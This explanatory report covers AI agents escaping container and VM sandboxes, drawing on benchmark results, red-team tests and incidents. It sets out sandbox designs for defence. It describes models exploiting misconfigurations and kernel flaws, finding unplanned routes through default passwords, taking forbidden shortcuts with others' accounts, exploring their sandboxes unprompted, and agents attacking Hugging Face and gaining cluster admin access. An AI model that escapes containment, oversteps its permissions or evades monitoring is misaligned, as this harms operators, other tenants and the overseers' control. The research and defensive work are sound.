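The model is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but not which weakness the container has. It is also told that it is helping an ethical hacking company and may do "anything necessary to complete the challenge".

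The 18 tasks cover three layers:

- Four involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. One example is an account with too many permissions in Kubernetes.
- Eight involve the container runtime and its settings, such as privileged mode, an exposed Docker control socket, excess capabilities and old runc flaws.
- Six involve the kernel. Most use old flaws such as Dirty Pipe, and one uses a container that shares the host's process namespace.

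A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional with experience of container escapes would need to complete it. Two more experts then rated the tasks independently. One gave the same rating as the first expert on 11 of the 18 tasks, and the other did so on 10. No two experts differed by more than two points on any task.

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, which could still be as low as 57% if all five succeed, or as high as 43% if all five fail.

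### First results

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 solved the tasks at difficulties 1 and 2 in every attempt. They succeeded in about 40% of attempts at difficulty 3 and, in the paper's first results, in none at difficulties 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of all attempts and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in 16%.

Both models solved the same three of the seven difficulty-3 tasks, in 14 of 15 attempts, and never solved the other four. Two of the three solved tasks involved a capability that the container should not have had, and the third was Dirty Pipe. The unsolved tasks included both runc flaws. The 40% figure is an average across all seven tasks, and an operator's risk depends heavily on which weakness the container has.

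AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that the easier misconfigurations can readily arise in developer tools and hastily built agents. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) found examples in AI agents built for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). At least two of these agents gave their sandbox access to Docker's control socket, and three had no operating-system sandbox.

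### Newer models and a larger budget

Marchand and colleagues later published results for four newer models, which could each use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. The table shows the share of successful attempts at each difficulty level.

| Difficulty (tasks) | Expert's estimated time | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
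| 1 (3) | Under 10 min | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 (3) | 10–30 min | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 (7) | 30 min–2 h | 41% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 (2) | 30 min–1 h | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (3) | 1–2 h | 0% | 14% | 33% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| All (18) | – | 49% | 52% | 66% | 68% | 64% | 84% |

The paper gives different overall success rates for Opus 4.5 because it counts success in different ways. The first results give 0.49, which matches 44 successes in 90 planned attempts. The later table gives 0.52, or 44 in 84, apparently because it leaves out attempts interrupted by errors. The update also reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded on 56% of "samples", the paper's word for attempts, but that figure matches the share of tasks the model solved at least once (10 of 18). The later table also includes two successes on a difficulty-5 kernel task,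 although the paper says elsewhere that no model in the first round solved anything above difficulty 3.

Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, succeeded in about half of its attempts and solved 56% of the tasks at least once. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months later, succeeded in 84% of its attempts and solved every task at least once. Some of this improvement may be due to the larger budget rather than the better model.

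The two difficulty-4 tasks, both involving Kubernetes, were harder for the models than the difficulty-5 tasks. Only Mythos Preview solved them, in three of ten attempts. One of the additional experts had rated both tasks 3, and the other had rated one of them 3. The time a human expert needs therefore doesn't reliably predict which weaknesses a model can exploit.

Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it crashed its own sandbox. Sandbox crashes also accounted for 20 of Opus 4.6's 31 failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30 and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Most exploits broke only the container or the software managing it, but some disabled the whole virtual machine.

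Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because a real operator would probably notice it and the agent could no longer act. This is reasonable when someone is monitoring the system, but a platform that automatically replaces broken sandboxes could give the agent another attempt. On a shared host without the outer virtual machine, a failed kernel exploit could also crash every other tenant's container.

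### More tokens, more attempts and hints

Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For example, if a model succeeded in 30% of attempts with 100,000 tokens and 45% with a million, it would be expected to succeed in about 60% with ten million. The newer models followed this pattern on the easier tasks until they reached 100%. On the harder tasks their results levelled off, largely because of the crashes, so the limit of their ability is unclear.

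The pattern does not hold for every weakness. On one task involving an excess capability, successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the escape required a minimum amount of work. A token limit below that level would probably have stopped the model. On the task with the shared process namespace, successful attempts used widely varying numbers of tokens, so several short attempts might work as well as one long one.

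Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a likely escape. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Mythos Preview solved one of the difficulty-4 tasks in one of five attempts. If its true success rate on that task is 20%, the chance of at least one escape is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. Attempts in the first round often cost about $1 each, so the price would deter few attackers. Limiting the tokens in each session gives little protection if the agent can start new sessions indefinitely.

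In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 either the type of weakness in the container or the specific flaw. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, these hints greatly helped both models, which suggests that finding the weakness is much of the early work. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 finds useful information about its surroundings when it has to explore them without hints.

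An attacker could include such a hint in a prompt injection. An agent that can search the web can also get one from a public security advisory.

### Routes the researchers had not planned

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had reached the flag in four unintended ways. In two cases, the model connected over the network from the container to the virtual machine and logged in. One model guessed the default password of the software that created the virtual machine. The other used that software's default login key, which is public, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered where to find the key online.

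In the other two cases, the container had an old kernel with more than one flaw, and the model exploited a flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. In one of them, Opus 4.5 worked out from the kernel version that an older, well-known flaw should also be present and exploited that instead.

The researchers turned off password logins, replaced the default keys, and removed the kernel feature or capability that each of the other routes needed. Even specialists building a test of container escape had overlooked a default password, so an ordinary development team is likely to overlook similar things.

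### Ability and inclination

SandboxEscapeBench is meant to measure how well a model can escape a sandbox when told to. The risk also depends on how likely the model is to try when nobody has asked it to, or when its instructions forbid it.

In practice, a model's skill at escaping is hard to separate from its willingness to try. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of attempts, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in its training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first response and used the language of refusal in about 46% of its attempts, often asking for proof of authorisation. In 92% of its failures, it stopped working before it had used up its tokens. Its low score may therefore reflect reluctance as much as lack of skill. Such reluctance is not a reliable safeguard, because the models that refused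 often carried on and sometimes completed the task.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured inclination more directly by giving ten models ordinary jobs, such as submitting a computing task before a deadline. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using someone else's higher-privileged account. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions of the test. Agents took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that the job was critical had no comparable effect.

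Most of these shortcuts were much milder than breaking out of a sandbox, so 5.1% is not an estimate of how often a model would try to escape. The effect of blocking the official procedure is more useful to operators, and it resembles the incident in which OpenAI's agents, facing many tasks that no model had solved, attacked Hugging Face. Operators can make such behavior less likely by checking that a task is possible and by giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck.

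Agents also explore their surroundings without being told to escape. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, reports that agents listed environment variables, tried to open databases and contacted services on the local machine. GPT-5.4 examined a database belonging to its own agent software and then remarked that it had reached the edge of the sandbox. An agent that searches like this may be honestly trying to finish its task, but it can uncover an exposed control socket.

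An agent can break into a system without wanting to escape. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's account, in which agents were looking for the answers to their test, with Anthropic's, in which Claude wrongly believed that real systems were part of an exercise. The paper notes that research on deception and power-seeking suggests possible explanations for such behaviour but does not establish which one caused these incidents.

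### Defended containers and virtual machines

The 18 tasks do not measure how often a model can escape a correctly configured container on an updated host, because every container has a planted weakness with a known solution. AISI says every successful escape in the first round used a flaw that was already public. No task required the models to find new flaws, so the results do not show whether they could have.

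Nobody monitored the agents during their attempts, and they had no need to hide what they were doing, both of which made escape easier than it would be on a well-run platform. The lack of web search and lasting memory may have made it harder. The tests did not cover attacks on the hypervisor or attempts to persuade people to help.

The paper's advice has also become more cautious, or at least changed in emphasis. Edera, which sells isolation based on virtual machines, quotes the paper as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes "remain appropriate isolation for current models". The updated version instead recommends that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

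Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company's own product blocked attacks on 16 of the 18 weaknesses and limited the effect of another. The remaining attack worked because the operator had shared the host's file system with the sandbox. Edera tested 14 cases on a live system and assessed the other four on paper.

Edera claims "zero escapes" but excludes the shared file system, which it considers the operator's mistake. SandboxEscapeBench deliberately includes such mistakes, so excluding this one makes the comparison with Docker unfair. Edera also counts Dirty Pipe and an older kernel flaw as blocked partly because its default kernel is too new to have them, but an updated Docker host would not have them either. The stronger evidence for Edera's approach is that the attacker gained control of only the guest's kernel from its privileged containers.

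Edera then gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access in one of its virtual machines, along with the product's documentation, and told it to break out. The model tried for days and failed. This was a single test by a company with an interest in the result, and Mythos Preview did considerably better than Opus 4.6 on SandboxEscapeBench.

In the test by Trail of Bits, GPT-5.6-Cyber had to find its own way to escape a virtual machine, with no planted flaw to exploit. The firm counts three escapes from QEMU, but the first only crashed the host before the agent could read the target file. The agent software ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there. This setup could have let the agent cheat, but the tester planned to check any final exploit for cheating.

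Trail of Bits also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent did not escape, but it crashed the machine by exploiting more Linux kernel flaws, all of which Linux's developers had already fixed. The tester thinks the agent might have escaped with more time, but considers Firecracker a much harder target than QEMU.

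## Combining layers and matching them to the workload

In OpenAI's July incident, an agent gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox. The outbound network controls still held, but the shared package service provided a way around both layers.

### When a second layer helps

A second layer reduces the risk if an attacker has to get through both layers to do the same harm. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each of two layers has a 0.05 chance of failing in an attack and they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or once in 400 attacks. If there is also a 0.02 chance that a single shared cause defeats both, the total rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 0.022, which is about once in 45 attacks.

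With the same numbers, a third layer that also fails 5% of the time would lower the total chance of failure only to 0.020, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Halving the chance of the shared cause would lower the total to 0.012. An operator with two decent layers should therefore look for shared causes of failure before adding a third.

Differences in attackers' skill also make the layers' failures correlated. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.01 chance of defeating each of two layers and the other half have a 0.09 chance. Each layer fails 5% of the time on average, but both fail with probability 0.0041, compared with 0.0025 if the failures were independent. This is because most attackers who defeat one layer are from the more skilled half, who are also more likely to defeat the other. Models that are good at finding flaws make this worse. Anthropic says its more capable models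 make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid.

The multiplication does not apply to layers that protect different things, such as a microVM that protects the host and a network rule that stops code from sending out stolen keys.

### What real layers share

The same host kernel enforces every layer of a hardened container, including namespaces, seccomp and AppArmor, so one kernel flaw could defeat several of them at once. PwnEscape might defeat Firecracker's microVM and its jailer together for the same reason. Superuser, the magazine of the foundation that hosts Kata Containers, describes how an attacker who reaches the kernel of one machine in a cluster can then take over the software that manages the whole cluster.

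Layers can also fail together when someone gains control of the software that manages them. According to OpenAI, its agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters and, in another, started a privileged pod with access to the host's files. Someone with that much control does not have to break out of a sandbox, because they can start a new one without restrictions. A shared credential can have a similar effect on a smaller scale, as when agents in separate OpenAI test runs used the same login to leave each other messages.

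Late patching can also leave two layers vulnerable at once. The guest and the host often both run Linux, and the same team may update them. If that team falls behind, an attacker could combine a flaw in each, such as Dirty Frag and Zapscape.

Operators can make some controls more independent by enforcing them in different places. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which a gateway checks an agent's requests to its tools, and the Kubernetes server separately refuses certain changes, such as deleting a running application. An agent that steals a login token and bypasses the gateway is still subject to the server's rules.

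### A hardened container inside a microVM

Hardening the container inside a microVM adds a step to an attack on the host. If the npm install script runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, it must first exploit the guest kernel to get the privileges that Januscape, Zapscape and ITScape require. It then needs a working exploit for the host.

Docker Sandboxes gives the agent full control of the microVM, including root access. The agent can then install system packages without approval, but an attack on the host needs one less step. An operator who knows which packages the agent will need can put them in the image and keep the restrictions inside the microVM.

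### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox creates, pauses and deletes sandboxes on a Kubernetes cluster, and relies on gVisor or Kata Containers to confine the code. The operator writes a sandbox template, and the agent platform claims a sandbox when it needs one. According to Kubernetes (2026), starting a new pod adds about a second, so the project can keep a pool of sandboxes that are already running.

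The operator also has to make sure that every sandbox uses gVisor or Kata, because Kubernetes normally starts an ordinary container if a pod's description names neither. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides rules that make the cluster refuse such a sandbox. The rules also forbid root users, added capabilities, host directories and the host's network, and require limits on processor time and memory. They also cover containers that run only during startup, among which an attacker might otherwise hide a privileged one. The policy has no effect until an administrator installs it, and it accepts only gVisor, so an operator who uses Kata has to adapt it.

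Agent Sandbox is designed for agents that keep their files for a long time and are often idle. It can pause them and give them storage that survives a restart. This suits an assistant that works for one person over several weeks, but any malware in the storage survives too. For code from many users, the operator should set a deletion time and give the next session empty storage. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) lists deletion times among the project's features. The project is also exploring ways for sandboxes on the same host to share memory. Operators with several tenants should avoid memory sharing because it can create side channels.

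Network rules need separate attention. Google Cloud says its managed version of Agent Sandbox supports a policy that denies all traffic by default. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design that starts from the same rule and usually gives sandboxes no outside access. The design is sensible, but the paper reports no measurements of how well it resists attack or how much it slows agents down.

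### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

UK AISI built its toolkit for tests whose risks vary widely. Inspect, its open-source framework for testing models, runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests. The toolkit can run these commands in Docker containers, on a Kubernetes cluster or, for high-risk tests, in virtual machines managed by Proxmox. AISI also lists an add-on for virtual machines on Amazon's cloud.

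The person responsible for a test and its technical lead choose the isolation case by case. They grade the isolation of tools, host and network separately, so a weak choice for one, such as the open internet access in AISI's July incident, is visible even when the others are strong.

Inspect reads everything the sandbox returns, so it is part of the attack surface. AISI says that agents may in future use that output to attack Inspect's Python code, and that it is considering how to prevent this. AISI has helped the US Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research adopt the toolkit. This saves them from building their own, but a serious flaw in Inspect would affect all of them.

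### OpenAI's redesigned architecture

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI required every workload on the affected research platform to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outbound network access from those workloads. It also removed the package service, Artifactory, from the platform.

OpenAI then described a permanent design that assumes any single sandbox, service or machine may fail. High-risk or untrusted code must run in a virtual machine. Separate sets of network controls work independently at the sandbox and cluster levels. Technical controls are meant to prevent a sandbox or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk code must not reach the internet directly or through another system, except through a caching service that OpenAI allows for specific tasks. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes use.

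The most important change is in how supporting services are treated, since the package service was the agents' main way out. The second network layer will help most if it has separate credentials and management software, because the layers are not independent if an attacker can change both from one administrator account. The caching service also needs close attention, because agents used an earlier web cache to publish a relay on Hugging Face.

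### Keeping the layers working

Using a fresh sandbox for each session and destroying it afterwards also makes the host easier to patch. To restart a host without interrupting anyone, the operator stops placing new sandboxes there and waits for the existing ones to finish. If no sandbox may run for longer than an hour, the host is empty within an hour. An operator with 100 hosts who updates five at a time and needs 15 minutes for each restart can then update the whole fleet in about 25 hours. A sandbox that runs for three weeks can delay its host's update by three weeks, unless the operator is willing to pause or stop it.

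Tenants who pay for stronger separation, or whose data is especially sensitive, should have their own physical machines. They then don't share a host kernel or processor with other tenants, though they may still share storage, a network and the software that starts their sandboxes.

Operators also need to detect attempted escapes, not just successful ones. OpenAI is adding host sensors and tripwires, which are decoys, such as a fake key, that no legitimate task should touch. Repeated sandbox crashes should also trigger an alert, since failed kernel exploits often cause them. Operators then need to act on the alerts. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody responds. The two-hour delay alleged in California's lawsuit suggests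 that people may not respond fast enough.

The operator has to test the sandbox regularly from inside, where hostile code would start. A test program should try to reach the internet, the cloud metadata service, Docker's control socket and a neighbouring sandbox. Because a working outer layer can hide a broken inner one, the operator should also test each layer separately, in an environment with nothing valuable in it. For example, if both the sandbox and the cluster block a connection, a single test from inside cannot show whether both are still working.

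Kubernetes' admission policy comes with tests that submit 17 forbidden configurations and check that the server refuses each one. The tests catch mistakes in the rules but not flaws in gVisor. Settings also diverge over time. Maiti found that his company's agents ran different software versions and had inconsistent security controls. One agent had 12 access keys in a shell settings file. The company now uses another agent to look for such problems, but that agent can reach every machine in the fleet and the cloud metadata service. It needs stricter limits than the agents it inspects, or it becomes a shared cause of failure.

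### A data-analysis tool for many customers

Suppose a company lets customers upload a spreadsheet and ask questions about it. A model writes Python code to find the answers, and most sessions last a few minutes. Anyone can open an account, so the company should expect some customers to submit hostile code. It most needs to protect the other customers' data.

A hardened container inside a microVM, with one microVM per session, is a good choice here. The microVM needs no network card, because the image can include the usual data-analysis packages and the agent's software can send in the spreadsheet and collect the results through its own channel. If the host has an Intel or AMD processor and the guest has no nested virtualization or network card, the guest cannot use the known routes for any of the four Linux escapes of 2026. New flaws will appear, but the guests can reach less of the code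 that might contain them.

The microVMs should run on bare-metal machines that the company can patch within days. If the company has only rented virtual machines, gVisor is the better choice because it avoids nested virtualization. Python imports are slower in gVisor, but starting sandboxes in advance can hide the delay.

The code's output can also leak private data. If the code produces a chart as a web page, the page could load an image from an attacker's server when the customer opens it, with private data in the image's address. The company can avoid this by accepting only plain images and tables.

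### A GPU training job running model-written code

An AI company asks an agent to improve a training program and run it for several days on a server with eight GPUs. No outside customers are involved, and most mistakes will be innocent. But the agent may install a malicious package, and the server holds training data and model weights worth stealing.

The company should give the job the whole server and pass all eight GPUs through to one virtual machine. With containers, a flaw in the GPU driver or the NVIDIA Container Toolkit could give the code control of the host and any credentials on it. That risk outweighs the simplicity of containers, even though there is less to separate without other tenants. Using the whole server also avoids splitting NVLink connections between tenants. The usual precautions with ECC, the IOMMU and firmware still apply, but confidential mode is unnecessary because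 the goal is to protect the host.

The training job can read its data from read-only storage and write its results to a new folder with a key that works only there. It has no internet access. If training spans several servers, the fast connections between them usually make it impractical to sandbox each one separately. The operator should put the whole group behind one boundary and keep other jobs off those servers.

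Long training runs save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which let the operator stop the job, patch the host and continue. But loading a checkpoint in some formats, including those based on Python's pickle, can run code contained in the file. A malicious checkpoint could therefore attack the operator's other machines after the job has ended. The Safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of them.

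### A cyber-capability evaluation

When a laboratory tests how well an unreleased model can attack computer systems, it turns off the model's safeguards and gives it many attempts. The operator should assume that the model will find a flaw in anything it can reach, so shared services are a greater danger than in an ordinary coding task.

Each run should have its own microVM on machines used for nothing else. Those machines need their own network, administrator accounts and package mirror, with no route to the internet or the laboratory's other systems. The simulated targets go on the same network. This removes most of the shared causes of failure. It also protects against the kind of mistake that connected Anthropic's tests to the internet, because changing a setting cannot open a connection where there is no cable.

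A complete air gap, meaning no network connection to anything outside, is harder because the model runs on expensive GPUs and its commands have to reach the sandbox. The laboratory would have to move GPUs and a copy of the weights into the isolated network and protect the weights from the agents there. Updates would have to come in on physical media, which slows patching, and people could carry malicious files out with the results.

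For most such evaluations, the better choice is a physically separate network with one narrow connection to the model. A small relay on that connection should pass only commands and text output, limit their size, and refuse connections that start inside the isolated network. The relay can still be attacked, and the software that reads the output must treat that output as hostile. A full air gap makes sense for a model that has already broken out of a strong version of this design, or for tests that could do severe damage outside if containment failed.

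The laboratory should test the boundary from inside before every series of runs, and rehearse stopping all the agents at once. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* says that none of the company's attacking agents have escaped a design with seven independent layers. This is encouraging, but it is a security company's own claim, and a more capable model could escape.

### Grading sandboxes

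Buyers have little information for judging a vendor's claim that a product is secure. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what happened. Each layer gets a strength score from 0, for no protection, to 4, for a sandbox that does not contain what an attacker would target. A second score measures how finely the operator can adjust the layer's protection.

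The method exposes common gaps. E2B, which runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, gets 4 for isolation from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them. The taxonomy also lists the layers that each threat involves. Data theft counts as addressed only if the file, network and credential scores are all at least 2. E2B alone fails this test because of its credentials score, but it passes when combined with Warden, a tool that scores 2 for credentials.

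Combined products receive the higher of their two scores in each layer. This works when one product covers a layer the other lacks, but it doesn't raise the score for two independent network controls or lower it for a shared credential. The combined score may also be too high, because adding Warden does not remove raw keys if E2B still puts them in the sandbox. A strength of 4 for a microVM is also too high, because the guest can still attack the VMM and the host kernel.

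In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, tried to apply the taxonomy to OpenAI's test environment. He gave the network a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1, but could not score several layers from public information. He notes that most of the taxonomy's product scores come from documentation rather than testing. The taxonomy does not measure how quickly an alert reaches a person or what happens after containment fails.

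Adversa AI, a security company, rates whole agents with a single number:

score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A is the attack surface, B is the damage the agent could do and D is the strength of its defences. The score equals B when D is 7, and half of B when D is 0 and A is 5. It is meant to measure how much capability a company can safely adopt, so a more powerful agent can score higher than a less dangerous one, which makes the score a poor guide to whether a sandbox will contain the agent.

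Buyers can learn more by asking for evidence that these scores omit: how long the operator took to patch its hosts after the last kernel escape, which components the layers share, how an independent tester tried to break out of the sandbox, and how long it takes to stop every running sandbox.
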